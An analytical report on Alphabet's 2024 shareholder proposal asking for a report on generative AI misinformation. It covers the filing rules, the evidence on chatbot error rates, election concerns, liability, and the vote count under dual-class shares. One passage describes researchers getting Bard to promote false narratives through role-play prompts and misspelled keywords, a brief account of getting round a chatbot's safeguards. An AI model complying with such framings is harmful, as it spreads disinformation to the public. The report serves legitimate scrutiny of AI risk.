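# The 2024 Alphabet shareholder proposal on generative AI misinformation

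## What the proposal asked for and how it reached the ballot

Proposal 12 asked the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, for a yearly report on the risk that its generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) spreads false information. It was a shareholder proposal, a request that a shareholder places on the ballot of a company's annual meeting. The board advised shareholders to vote against it, and it failed at the annual meeting on 7 June 2024. *Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), records 17.61% of votes in favour. The non-profit Open MIC, one of the filers, estimated support among independent shareholders at 45.7% in *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024). That estimate excludes the founders' special shares and a small group of insiders.

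### Rule 14a-8

Shareholders of a large American company usually vote by proxy before its annual meeting rather than attend. They vote on a card that the company sends with its proxy statement, which lists the items up for a vote and the board's advice on each. A proposal that isn't on the card has little chance. So since 1942 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to include shareholder proposals that meet certain conditions, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). The requirement is now Rule 14a-8.

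A shareholder does not need much stock to file a proposal. The version of the SEC's *Shareholder proposals* that applied in 2024 let a shareholder file after holding $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Only voting stock counts, so an investor who owned only Alphabet's Class C shares, which have no vote, could not file. Shareholders may not pool their holdings to reach the minimum. Each may submit one proposal per meeting, of at most 500 words including the supporting argument, and must offer the company times to discuss it.

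A company that wants to keep a proposal off the ballot has thirteen substantive grounds to choose from, and the burden of proof is on the company. It must send the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files the final proxy statement. In practice companies also ask for a "no-action" letter, in which SEC staff say they will not recommend enforcement if the company leaves the proposal out. These letters bind nobody, but according to the Congressional Research Service they do much to settle which proposals reach a vote. For a proposal about AI, the obvious grounds are that it concerns the company's "ordinary business operations", or that the company has already substantially done what it asks. There is also a ground for proposals that keep coming back. A company may refuse a similar proposal if the last vote was recent and support fell below 5% of votes cast after one vote, 15% after two,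 or 25% after three or more. (Votes cast are the votes for plus the votes against, without abstentions.)

If the proposal goes to a vote, the company prints it with its supporting statement and may add an argument against it. The company must show that argument to the shareholder who filed the proposal at least 30 days before filing the final proxy statement, so the shareholder can complain to the SEC about anything materially false.

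Proposal 12 was a request, so even a majority vote would have put pressure on Alphabet's directors without forcing them to produce a report. State corporate law puts directors in charge of running a company, and the SEC concluded long ago that shareholders generally cannot use a proposal to give them orders. The main exception is bylaw amendments. Under a note in its rule on shareholder proposals, the SEC assumes that a recommendation to the board is proper unless the company demonstrates otherwise, which is why the great majority of shareholder proposals are requests.

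On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8 and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). McRitchie, who is campaigning against the change, writes in *Lobby Day* (2026) that public comments closed on 20 November and that a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings.

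### The text of the request

Proposal 12 appears in Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024). Its formal request is one long sentence, the resolved clause, which follows most of a page of reasons. In it, shareholders "request the Board issue a report" within one year of the annual meeting and update it annually.

The first edition would therefore have been due by 7 June 2025. In the supporting statement, the filers stressed the urgency of the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Mexico and Russia. But India, Mexico and Russia had voted before Alphabet's shareholders did, and the deadline fell seven months after the American election. The request therefore could not have guaranteed a report in time for any of the four elections, though the report might have been useful for later ones.

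The proposal asked the board to assess risks "to the Company's operations and finances, and to public welfare". Companies routinely disclose risks to their operations and finances. Public welfare is a wider category because it includes harm that never appears in Alphabet's accounts. If a chatbot gave voters the wrong date for an election, the error would belong in the report even if Alphabet lost no money over it.

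According to the clause, these risks come from Alphabet's role in "facilitating" misinformation and disinformation "generated, disseminated, and/or amplified" using generative AI. Misinformation is false information spread without intent to deceive, while disinformation is spread deliberately to deceive. A chatbot that invents a medical reference produces misinformation. If someone uses the same chatbot to write a fake news story, they are making disinformation, and the company's role is supplying the tool.

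That wording plainly includes false output from Google's own models, such as the chatbot Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024. It also seems to include a deepfake (a video faked with AI) that somebody made with another firm's software and uploaded to YouTube, which Google owns, because the clause covers AI falsehoods that Alphabet facilitated, no matter whose AI produced them. The lead filer, Arjuna Capital, read it that way. Its letter to shareholders, *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), listed deepfakes of Black celebrities on YouTube among its examples. The letter also held Alphabet responsible for removing false information from YouTube "whether AI-generated or not", a responsibility that has no basis in the clause.

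A nearly identical proposal at Meta, the parent company of Facebook, used the phrase "disseminated or generated", as quoted in *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024). The Alphabet proposal also included "amplified". The filers do not explain the addition in any of their letters, but it suits Alphabet, whose search engine and video site can carry a falsehood to a far larger audience than its author could reach.

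After the risks, the report was to cover the steps that Alphabet "plans to take to remediate those harms" and how it would measure whether they worked, though the filers named no metric. Open MIC, in *Generative AI & Disinformation* (2024), described the task as measuring the company's performance "against the standards the company has set for itself" and publishing the findings once a year. Alphabet would have chosen the standards but would have had to disclose them to shareholders.

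Under Proposal 12, the board would have issued the report itself, "at reasonable cost" and without proprietary or legally privileged information. The request did not include an outside auditor, changes to any product, limits on releasing new models or targets for error rates. The board could therefore have complied fully with a report that had little substance. Proposal 13, the next item on the ballot, was more demanding because its filers wanted an independent third party to assess the human rights impact of Google's AI-driven advertising.

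The filers had a legal reason to keep the request modest, though. SEC staff may let a company exclude a proposal that tries to "micromanage" it, and a proposal that dictates methods or thresholds risks exclusion. A modest request also fit the filers' stated position, as Open MIC said that the proponents were not opposed to generative AI.

### The filers

In the proxy statement, Alphabet named only the lead filer, Arjuna Capital, which represented the shareholder Stephen Schewel. It mentioned "a number of other co-filers" and offered their details on request, as the rule permits. Arjuna is an investment firm that specialises in sustainable investing and managed $319 million, according to an article that Open MIC republished as *'Existential Risks'*.

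In a notice before the votes, Open MIC (2024) listed itself, Arjuna and the campaign group Ekō as co-filers of the resolutions at Alphabet and Meta. Azzad Asset Management may also have co-filed at Alphabet. It co-filed at Microsoft, and Open MIC has called it a partner in the filings at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft taken together, but neither fact establishes that it filed at Alphabet.

Open MIC, the Open Media and Information Companies Initiative (*AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”*), is a non-profit that tries to change the conduct of technology and media companies through their shareholders. Shareholders cannot pool their holdings to qualify, so a non-profit that co-files a proposal must own enough stock itself or act for someone who does. Most of the work comes after the filing, when Open MIC tries to persuade other investors, asset managers and the firms that advise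 them on voting. For the 2024 votes, its advocacy director wrote a guide, *2024 Shareholder Resolutions on Generative AI & Disinformation* (Dheere, 2024), with messages that sympathetic investors could use with companies, clients and fellow shareholders.

### From Microsoft to Alphabet

Arjuna first filed the request at Microsoft, on behalf of Krist Novoselic, the bassist and co-founder of Nirvana, and in partnership with Open MIC. Arjuna Capital's *Microsoft Investors Weigh in on Generative Artificial Intelligence’s Mis- and Disinformation Problem* lists Ekō, Azzad, the Meyer Memorial Trust and the Marguerite Casey Foundation as co-filers. Novoselic presented it as Proposal 13 at the annual meeting on 7 December 2023, where it won about 21% of the vote, a good result for a first attempt. This was far above the 5% that a proposal needs in its first vote, so the filers could bring it back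 to Microsoft the next year. According to Dheere, the supporters included Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the New York City Comptroller's office and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS.

They took it to Alphabet and Meta first. Open MIC announced the two filings in *Ahead of This Year's Elections, Shareholders Demand Transparency from Big Tech*, which is undated but refers to the Microsoft vote as having happened "last month", so it is probably from January 2024. The Alphabet filing may have been a little earlier, because proposals have to arrive at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. If Alphabet's 2023 statement came out in late April, as the 2024 one did, the deadline was around the end of December.

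Meanwhile, SEC staff decided whether a company could exclude proposals of this kind on the ground that AI is part of its ordinary business. The AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, which are linked to the American trade union federation, had submitted a proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines for it. In October 2023 Apple's lawyers asked the staff to let the company exclude the proposal. They argued that AI was integral to virtually every Apple product, so the report could cover product research, supply chains, staffing and almost anything else. They also cited a long line of letters in which the staff had treated a company's choice of technology as a matter for management.

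The SEC staff disagreed, telling Apple in a letter of 3 January 2024 that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters and does not seek to micromanage the Company" (SEC, 2024). Disney received the same answer that day about a similar proposal (Tonkovic, 2024). These were the staff's first responses on AI transparency proposals, according to the law firm Perkins Coie in *Corp Fin Doesn’t Grant No-Action Relief for “AI Transparency” Proposals*. At least half a dozen companies had reportedly received such proposals by then. The Apple proposal received 37.5% of the shareholder vote in February.

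An SEC staff letter deals with one proposal at one company and isn't binding, so Goldman went too far in writing in Fortune that the SEC had "ruled" that companies like Apple could not keep such matters from a vote. But the Apple letter did make the ordinary-business argument look weak for Alphabet. Apple's lawyers could at least object that the proposal they faced covered every use of AI in the company, whereas Alphabet's was limited to false information and its filers had tied it to elections, a very clear public issue.

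There is no sign that Alphabet tried to exclude the proposal, though the evidence is indirect. The company had roughly a month to act after seeing the Apple letter, since the deadline, 80 days before the proxy statement, was about 6 February. The version that the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (2024), an investor coalition, listed as filed matches the printed text, so the SEC staff evidently did not make the filers revise it. Dheere, writing in April, noted that Apple had tried to exclude its proposal but did not say the same of Alphabet. None of this rules out a request that the company withdrew or the staff turned down.

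Alphabet's proxy statement is dated 26 April 2024, though Open MIC's campaign timeline gives the date as 29 April. Shareholders submitted twelve of its fourteen items, and the board recommended voting against all twelve. On Proposal 12, the board said that Alphabet's existing policies, testing and public reporting already dealt with the problem.

The filers replied within days, in exempt solicitations. These are letters, filed with the SEC, in which the sender urges other shareholders to vote a certain way without asking for authority to vote on their behalf. Arjuna ended its letter, dated 3 May, by responding directly to the board that a description of policies is no substitute for an assessment of whether they work. Open MIC's letter followed on 7 May. On 23 May ISS, an influential proxy adviser (a firm that recommends to investors how to vote), supported Proposal 12.

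## The case for the report and Alphabet's case against it

In its reply to Proposal 12, Alphabet's board conceded that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini, "occasionally produce incorrect or inaccurate outputs". The two sides disagreed about how much harm those errors could do and whether shareholders already had enough information to judge.

### How often Google's AI is wrong

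The filers wrote in the proposal that Google's Palm chat model had produced "hallucinations", or made-up content, 27% of the time, the highest rate of any system tested. The figure comes from *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a November 2023 test by Vectara, which sells AI search tools. Vectara asked eleven models to summarise about a thousand documents using only the text of each one. A smaller model that Vectara had trained for the purpose then judged whether each summary stuck to its source. Palm chat failed on 27.2% of the documents, and GPT-4, the best performer, on 3.0%.

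The filers had the ranking right, but they called these failures misinformation, which Vectara didn't test for. A summary fails its test if it adds anything the source doesn't contain, even if the addition is true. The test also doesn't show how often Bard gave the public false answers in 2023. Palm chat's summaries were long, averaging 221 words against 36 for Google's plainer Palm model, which had a failure rate of 12.1%. By August 2025 Vectara reported much lower rates for newer Google models, 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it had replaced the scoring model by then, so the comparison with 2023 is rough.

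In its letter to shareholders, Arjuna Capital added a figure of 78%, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat* (2023). The Center, a campaign group, drew up 100 false narratives on subjects from vaccines to the war in Ukraine, and its researchers spent up to 15 minutes on each one trying to make Bard promote it. They succeeded with 96, and in 78 cases Bard added nothing to correct the falsehood. Simple questions seldom worked, because Bard usually refused or disagreed. The researchers did better when they asked it to play a character or misspelled a keyword ("C0V1D"). An ordinary user would probably have met far fewer falsehoods, but the result is relevant to disinformation because a propagandist would be as persistent as the researchers were.

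The filers' claim about guardrails has weaker support. They wrote that researchers at Princeton, Virginia Tech and Stanford had found weaknesses in the guardrails that many companies, including Alphabet, rely on. But the researchers tested only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024). They examined whether a model's safety training survives when a customer trains the model further on other data. The study doesn't show whether Google's models had the same weakness, though they may well have.

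Individual mistakes were better evidence. In Google's demonstration video, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, although a European telescope had taken them. Arjuna also listed nonexistent medical papers, a defence of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory that cited invented newspaper articles, and Gemini's pictures of Nazis as people of colour. These examples showed that the problem was real, but not how common it was.

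The board answered that Google trains its models to give better answers, has people inside and outside the company try to make them fail, and filters out problematic outputs. It also pointed to a button in Gemini that lets users check a response against Google Search. The board gave no error rate with or without any of these precautions.

Outsiders have since produced better numbers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), is one of the largest tests on news. For the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and journalists graded 2,709 answers. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, the next worst. The gap came from sourcing problems, such as missing links or links to irrelevant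 pages. On accuracy alone, the four assistants were close, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers. One of Gemini's errors was to name Francis as the current pope a month after his death.

The broadcasters asked each assistant to use the broadcasters' own sources where possible. Most people wouldn't do this, so it may have made Gemini's sourcing look worse than it normally is. The instruction is a less plausible explanation for Gemini's accuracy problems, but those were becoming less common. The share of Gemini answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% in a similar BBC test six months earlier to 25% in the BBC's part of the later test.

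Breaking news and fake pictures are harder. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to publish articles on, and logged 39 major errors in five months. At least one Gemini model was involved in 24 of them. Full Fact didn't give the total number of questions, so there is no error rate. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them. The objection is fair for the two Gemini 2.5 models, but nine of the errors involved Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to what Full Fact described as Google's newest generation. By the time Google ran its retest, the charity's own corrections were also online for Gemini to find.

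Many people who never open a chatbot still see AI Overviews, the summaries that a Gemini model writes at the top of Google's search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and split the overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4.1% conflicted with the pages, and the other unsupported claims did not appear in the text that the researchers could retrieve. An unsupported claim may still be true. The start-up Oumi tested accuracy for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches from a standard set of factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The Decoder also reported that the linked sources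 did not confirm 56% of the correct answers in February, up from 37% in October, which made the answers harder for readers to check. Google said that the study had "serious holes".

### Elections

Arjuna weakened the filers' most urgent argument by mistakenly listing presidential elections in Turkey and Ukraine among those of 2024. Turkey had elected its president in May 2023, and Ukraine didn't hold its vote because of martial law. The proposal's own list was correct.

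The board replied by describing Google's general work on elections. Google shows voting information from electoral authorities, helps protect campaigns from cyberattacks, and bans demonstrably false claims that could undermine participation or trust in an election, including AI-generated ones. It also requires political advertisers to disclose synthetic content that misleadingly shows realistic people or events. This disclosure rule addresses deepfakes but does little about the filers' other worry about advertising, that AI would help people target particular groups of voters with false messages.

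Google had also made Gemini decline questions about elections and send users to Google Search, a blunter step that the board left out of its reply. Open MIC's letter quoted the refusal message as a sign of how little the product could do. The refusal looks more like Google's strongest protection, since a chatbot that won't discuss an election can't give anyone the wrong polling date. Where Gemini did answer, the results were poor. Arjuna cited researchers who had put questions about the coming European elections to several chatbots in ten languages and concluded that Gemini could not "provide reliably trustworthy answers".

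Refusals on news questions have since become rare. The EBU reported that Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the BBC's first test, in December 2024, and for none in the second. Those questions were about news in general, so Google may still have been blocking some questions about elections. Google does seem to limit AI answers in search, where Xu and colleagues found markedly fewer AI Overviews on politically sensitive topics.

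The flood of AI falsehoods that the filers feared doesn't seem to have arrived in 2024, at least in the United States. According to Lawfare, several analyses concluded that fears about AI in the presidential election were largely overblown, and that falsehoods still came from older methods such as simple video edits, memes and doctored headlines. This counts against the filers' forecast, but it isn't much evidence that Google's precautions worked, because a propagandist who can get by with a misleading caption has little need for Gemini, whether or not Google blocks that use.

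Lawfare sees a greater danger in chatbots that absorb propaganda from the web and repeat it to people who ask innocent questions. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested this in July 2026 with 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. For each story, they asked a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports better results than many researchers had feared. Six chatbots, including Gemini, debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average, and Google's AI Overviews did so most of the time.

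The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than a page of ordinary search links did, but the AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, taken together, did so more often. Google replied that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers still offered useful context and links.

Chatbots' ordinary mistakes may be a greater risk to voters than propaganda. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions, including some on voter ID, every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, but some presented outdated information as current or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

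### What the errors cost

Arjuna wrote that inaccurate information at the launch of Google's Bard in February 2023 set off an 11% fall in Alphabet's shares, worth $100 billion, and that Gemini's bad start a year later cost $96 billion. These figures are doubtful. The NPR story that Arjuna cited for the first fall put it at 9%, and Alphabet was worth nearly $1.4 trillion at the time, so a $100 billion loss would be between 7% and 8%. For the second fall, Open MIC cited a Forbes article that put the loss at $90 billion.

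A fall in the share price shows that investors lowered their expectations of the company, but not why. Microsoft had unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology the day before the 2023 fall, so investors had reason to worry about Google's search business even if Bard had named the right telescope. To isolate the effect of the mistake, an analyst would at least have to subtract that day's movement in the market and in the shares of similar companies. Even then, it would be hard to separate that effect from the effect of fear that Google was falling behind in AI. Such fear would complicate Arjuna's criticism that Google rushed, because if investors sold because they thought Google was late, a slower launch might have made the fall worse.

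The losses were also on paper, and they didn't last. Alphabet's market value closed above $2 trillion for the first time on 26 April 2024, the date of its proxy statement. Alphabet makes its money by helping people find reliable information, so it has a lot to lose if they stop trusting it, but two days of falling share prices are weak evidence of how much.

Arjuna made another financial argument, which doesn't depend on Alphabet's share price. Large investors tend to own shares across the whole market, so if misinformation damages the economy, they lose money on their other holdings even when Alphabet does well. A pension fund would therefore want to know about the harms that Alphabet's accounts leave out, which helps explain why the filers asked about public welfare. The reasoning seems right, but Arjuna did not estimate how much AI misinformation costs the economy, and the board did not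 respond to the argument.

### Whether Google is liable

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so Americans can rarely sue a website over what its users post. The filers argued that this probably won't protect text that Google's own models write. Their argument is good, because the law treats anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it. Google's best reply is that AI Overviews summarise other people's pages. But where an overview conflicts with the page it cites, as Xu and colleagues found for 4.1% of claims, Google can't easily attribute the claim to that page.

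Even without Section 230, Google wouldn't be liable for misinformation in general, because American law doesn't penalize false statements as such. A plaintiff usually has to show a specific injury, such as damage to reputation, and in a defamation case must also prove some degree of fault. A chatbot that gave a million voters the wrong polling date, for example, would not have defamed anyone.

The lawsuits against Google over false AI statements are therefore about reputations. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. The activist Robby Starbuck sued in October 2025, alleging that Google's AI had invented accusations of sexual crimes against him. At the end of 2025, neither court had decided whether Section 230 covers AI output. A Georgia court had rejected a radio host's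 claim against OpenAI on ordinary defamation grounds, so it did not need to decide that question. The board did not address liability in its reply. Open MIC listed several lawsuits in its letter, but they concerned copyright, advertising, and the copying of voices and likenesses, so they do not show the legal risk of misinformation.

### Policies and evidence that they work

The board mainly argued that Alphabet already did enough, starting with the AI Principles it published in 2018. Arjuna replied that Google's latest progress report on the principles described how the company governs AI and reduces risks, but left shareholders "to simply trust" that it does so effectively. Open MIC made the same complaint about Alphabet's guardrails, which outsiders cannot assess without knowing what the company measures and finds.

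According to press reports that Arjuna cited, two employees who reviewed Google's AI products recommended against releasing Bard in March 2023 because they believed the chatbot could make inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google released it that month as "an early experiment". The company may have had good reasons to overrule them, but shareholders could not have learned from the AI Principles that the reviewers had objected, or whether they turned out to be right.

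The board's most specific answer was to name two reports that Google produces for the European Union. One is a risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to examine and reduce risks to elections, public debate and public health. Its subject is close to what the filers wanted. However, companies have to publish these assessments only after an outside audit. The first round came out in November 2024, more than five months after the June vote, so shareholders could hardly have relied on it.

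They could read the other one, Google's report under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. The code then in force dated from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and Google had signed up for Search, YouTube and its advertising business. Of the topics in the request, such a report best covers the steps a company is taking, because signatories have to describe their policies and actions, including those on manipulated media. It covers risks much less, since the code does not call for an assessment of how AI falsehoods could affect a company's own operations and finances. On effectiveness, signatories supply figures for EU countries, but many of these count activity, such as the number of ads or videos removed. Removal counts don't show how much false material stayed up or how often Gemini makes errors.

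The board still has some reason to be reluctant. Any error rate depends heavily on the questions, as the spread of results from 2025 and 2026 shows, and critics can keep quoting a bad figure long after it is out of date. The filers did something like this with Palm chat's 27%. Yet Google's own complaints about outside tests strengthen the case for a report. It told NPR that the questions were not representative of normal use, and told Full Fact that most people don't reach Gemini through a developer channel. Google knows what people ask and which model answers them, while outsiders have to guess, so it could publish a fairer test than any of theirs. In 2025 the EBU asked for much the same thing when it called on AI developers to publish their results regularly, by language and market.

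## How the votes were counted and why the founders decided the result

Proposal 12 received 2,222,509,279 votes in favour and 10,395,758,258 against, with 34,188,738 abstentions, according to the *Form 8-K* (2024) in which Alphabet reported the meeting's results. Support was therefore 17.61% of the votes cast. Under Alphabet's slightly stricter approval rule, a proposal passes only if a majority of the voting power present and entitled to vote on it is in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. On that basis, support was 17.57%.

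Brokers held another 584,773,150 votes for clients who had given no instructions. They could use these votes only on routine business, which at this meeting meant the choice of auditor, so the votes had no effect on Proposal 12. Alphabet counted signed voting cards that shareholders had left blank as votes against the proposal, in line with the board's advice. The company didn't report how many of the votes against came from blank cards.

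### The three classes of share

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each and trade on the stock exchange. Class B shares carry ten votes each and don't trade, though their holders can convert them into Class A shares, one for one, at any time. Class C shares trade but have no vote.

The ten-vote shares date from Google's 2004 flotation, when the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, told investors they wanted a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons". The pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, which filed a proposal for equal voting rights at the 2024 meeting, wrote that most shareholders had opposed the later creation of Class C shares and that insiders had used their ten-vote shares to pass it. Class C lets Alphabet pay employees in stock without diluting the founders' votes, which helps explain why their control has been so steady. They had 51% of the votes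 and 11% of the equity in 2017 (Fortune, 2017), and 51.7% of the votes in April 2024.

On 9 April 2024, the date that determined who could vote at the meeting, Alphabet had 5,877,442,707 Class A shares and 866,994,411 Class B shares. Class B made up 13% of the voting shares but had almost 60% of the votes. Page had 26.7% of the total voting power and Brin had 25.0%, all from Class B shares.

Together the founders had about 7.53 billion votes. To pass, Proposal 12 needed a majority of the 12.65 billion votes present and eligible, or about 6.33 billion, so the founders could defeat it on their own. Even if everyone else had voted in favour, it would have received only 40.5%.

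Alphabet keeps individual votes confidential, but the totals make it almost certain that Page and Brin both voted against the proposal. Page had 3.89 billion votes and Brin 3.63 billion, each more than the total cast in favour. Both founders' votes must have been represented at the meeting, because only 1.31 billion votes were absent. The only other possibility is that a founder split his votes, which seems unlikely.

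### Support among other shareholders

Since the founders' votes decide every result, the filers preferred to quote the independent vote. Open MIC put this at 45.7% but didn't publish its calculation. If all the insiders voted against, the figure is the votes in favour divided by the votes cast by everyone else, but it is hard to decide who counts as an insider.

The table shows the results of this method for Proposal 12 and for Proposal 9, NorthStar's equal-voting proposal on the same ballot. Proposal 9 received 3,957,900,469 votes in favour and 8,675,994,919 against.

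| Whose votes are removed | Votes removed | Support for Proposal 12 | Support for equal voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 17.6% | 31.3% |
| Page and Brin | 7,525,251,880 | 43.6% | 77.5% |
| All directors and executive officers | 7,753,052,280 | 45.7% | 81.1% |
| Directors, executive officers and Eric Schmidt | 8,301,083,524 | 51.5% | 91.3% |
| All Class B shares | 8,669,944,110 | 56.3% | 99.8% |

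Open MIC almost certainly excluded the votes of all directors and executive officers, including the founders, because doing so reproduces its figures of 45.7% for Proposal 12 and 81% for equal voting.

Whether the proposal won a majority of the outside vote may depend on how Eric Schmidt is classified. Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, was no longer a director or officer in 2024, but he still had 3.8% of the voting power, mostly through Class B shares. Open MIC counted him as an independent shareholder in its figure. If he is an insider and voted against the proposal, support among the remaining outside shareholders was 51.5%.

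The 56.3% in the last row is an upper bound on support among Class A shareholders. It is exact only if every Class B share was voted against the proposal. The true figure is lower if some Class B shares weren't voted, because more of the opposition then came from Class A, or if some were voted in favour, because less of the support did.

The vote on the equal-voting proposal suggests that not all Class B holders sided with the board. If they had all voted against equal voting, Class A shareholders would have cast only about 6 million of the votes against it, out of almost 4 billion Class A votes. Alphabet's directors, its executive officers and Schmidt together held about 11 million Class A shares, and it's hard to believe that so few ordinary investors sided with the board. Some Class B holders who weren't on the board probably didn't vote, or voted for equal voting.

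Alphabet doesn't publish vote counts by share class, so outsiders can only estimate them, and campaigners' labels for these estimates can mislead. Schelde (2025), the chief investment officer of the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension, told Alphabet's shareholders that the proposal on targeted advertising had won over 47% support from Class A shareholders in both 2023 and 2024. But removing all Class B votes from the 2024 result gives 59.3% support, while removing only the votes of directors and executive officers gives 48.1%. His figure therefore seems to be an estimate of support among independent shareholders, not Class A shareholders.

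The founders had the power to decide the result, but the same arithmetic suggests that Proposal 12 would probably have failed at this meeting even if Class B shares had carried one vote each. If every Class B share had voted against it and all its support had come from Class A, it would have reached only 46.2%. Giving Class C holders a vote, as NorthStar wanted, could have changed the outcome, since there are nearly as many Class C shares as Class A.

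### The vote at Meta

Meta's shareholders had voted on their version of the proposal nine days earlier, on 29 May. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024) records 838,763,123 votes in favour and 4,175,425,461 against, or 16.7% support. Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*, from the week after the vote, put support among independent shareholders at 53.6%, but Open MIC's later announcement covering both companies put it at 56.3%.

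The first figure is right. Meta reported 3,448,102,660 Class B "shares" present at the meeting, but this must be the number of votes, because adding the Class A shares gives almost exactly the total that Meta recorded on the choice of auditor. Subtracting these Class B votes leaves 53.6% in favour. The later figure has the same digits in a different order, so it is probably a typing error. A change of method is unlikely, because the later announcement's 84% for Meta's equal-voting proposal matches the company's filing. The later figure also happens to match the upper bound for Class A at Alphabet, which could cause confusion.

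Defining an insider is much easier at Meta than at Alphabet. Arjuna Capital told Meta shareholders that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, owned 99.8% of Class B, so leaving Class B votes out of the count excludes almost no one else's. At Alphabet, people other than directors and executive officers held more than a tenth of Class B.

The overall percentages were close, but the proposal seems to have done better with outside shareholders at Meta than at Alphabet. Class B votes made up 69% of the votes cast at Meta, compared with 61% for Alphabet's directors and executive officers, so a similar overall result implied more support from Meta's other shareholders. Meta's lead depends on treating Schmidt and the remaining Class B holders at Alphabet as independent. Without Schmidt's votes, the lead shrinks to about two points.

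Shareholders also asked Meta in 2024 to publish its voting results by share class. PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta* argued that ordinary shareholders should be able to see when Class B votes had overridden them. The request received 17.1% of the vote overall and, by the same subtraction, about 55% without Class B.

### Proxy advisers and large investors

Proposal 12 came third among the twelve shareholder proposals, behind equal voting and the human rights assessment of targeted advertising, which received 18.6%. Proposal 11, on Alphabet's AI Principles and how the board oversees AI, received 7.4%. Holders of at least 1.28 billion votes therefore supported Proposal 12 but not Proposal 11. Many investors seem to have wanted more information about AI without wanting to change how the board supervises it.

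ISS backed Proposal 12, but its published reasoning concerns the matching proposal at Meta. Open MIC's *Shareholders Prepare to Vote on Handling of Generative AI* (2024) quotes ISS as saying that more disclosure about these risks "would be beneficial for shareholders". That reason applies equally well to Alphabet. ISS also cited a European investigation into whether Meta was doing enough against election disinformation, which was specific to Meta.

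The position of Glass Lewis, the other well-known proxy adviser, is less clear. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Alphabet Inc* (2025), written for the following year's meeting, supported a proposal for a report on the risks of how Alphabet obtains data for AI, on the ground that more disclosure would help shareholders understand how the company manages AI risks. The same reasoning would favour Proposal 12, but the firm opposed another AI proposal on the 2025 ballot, about discrimination by generative AI, so it doesn't support such requests automatically.

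Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, had voted for the original version at Microsoft. It said it would consider supporting a well-founded request for reasonable disclosure where a company's reporting didn't meet its needs as a financial investor, but not a proposal that prescribed detailed methods. The filers' modest wording suited that policy. The fund gave exactly the same explanation for supporting two other proposals at the meeting, on tax and on human rights, so the explanation is weak evidence of what the fund found missing in Microsoft's reporting on AI. A vote for the nearly identical text at Alphabet would have been consistent, unless the fund thought Alphabet already disclosed more.

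Judging by its general record, BlackRock probably voted against Proposal 12. *BlackRock Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (Morrison, 2025) reports that the asset manager supported about 11% of the 857 shareholder proposals it voted on worldwide in 2024. It considered most of the environmental and social ones "over-reaching" or without economic merit. According to a Reuters report republished by XM, BlackRock supported only 20 environmental and social proposals in the season to mid-2024, four of them on climate and nature. Proposal 12 could be among the other 16, but that is unlikely.

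Under Open MIC's definition of an insider, Proposal 12 fell about 210 million votes short of a majority of the independent vote. BlackRock could vote 372 million shares by itself, so if it voted against the proposal, switching would have raised independent support to 53%. Vanguard, the largest outside holder, reported a bigger stake of 494 million Class A shares. The two firms' votes could not have changed the official result.

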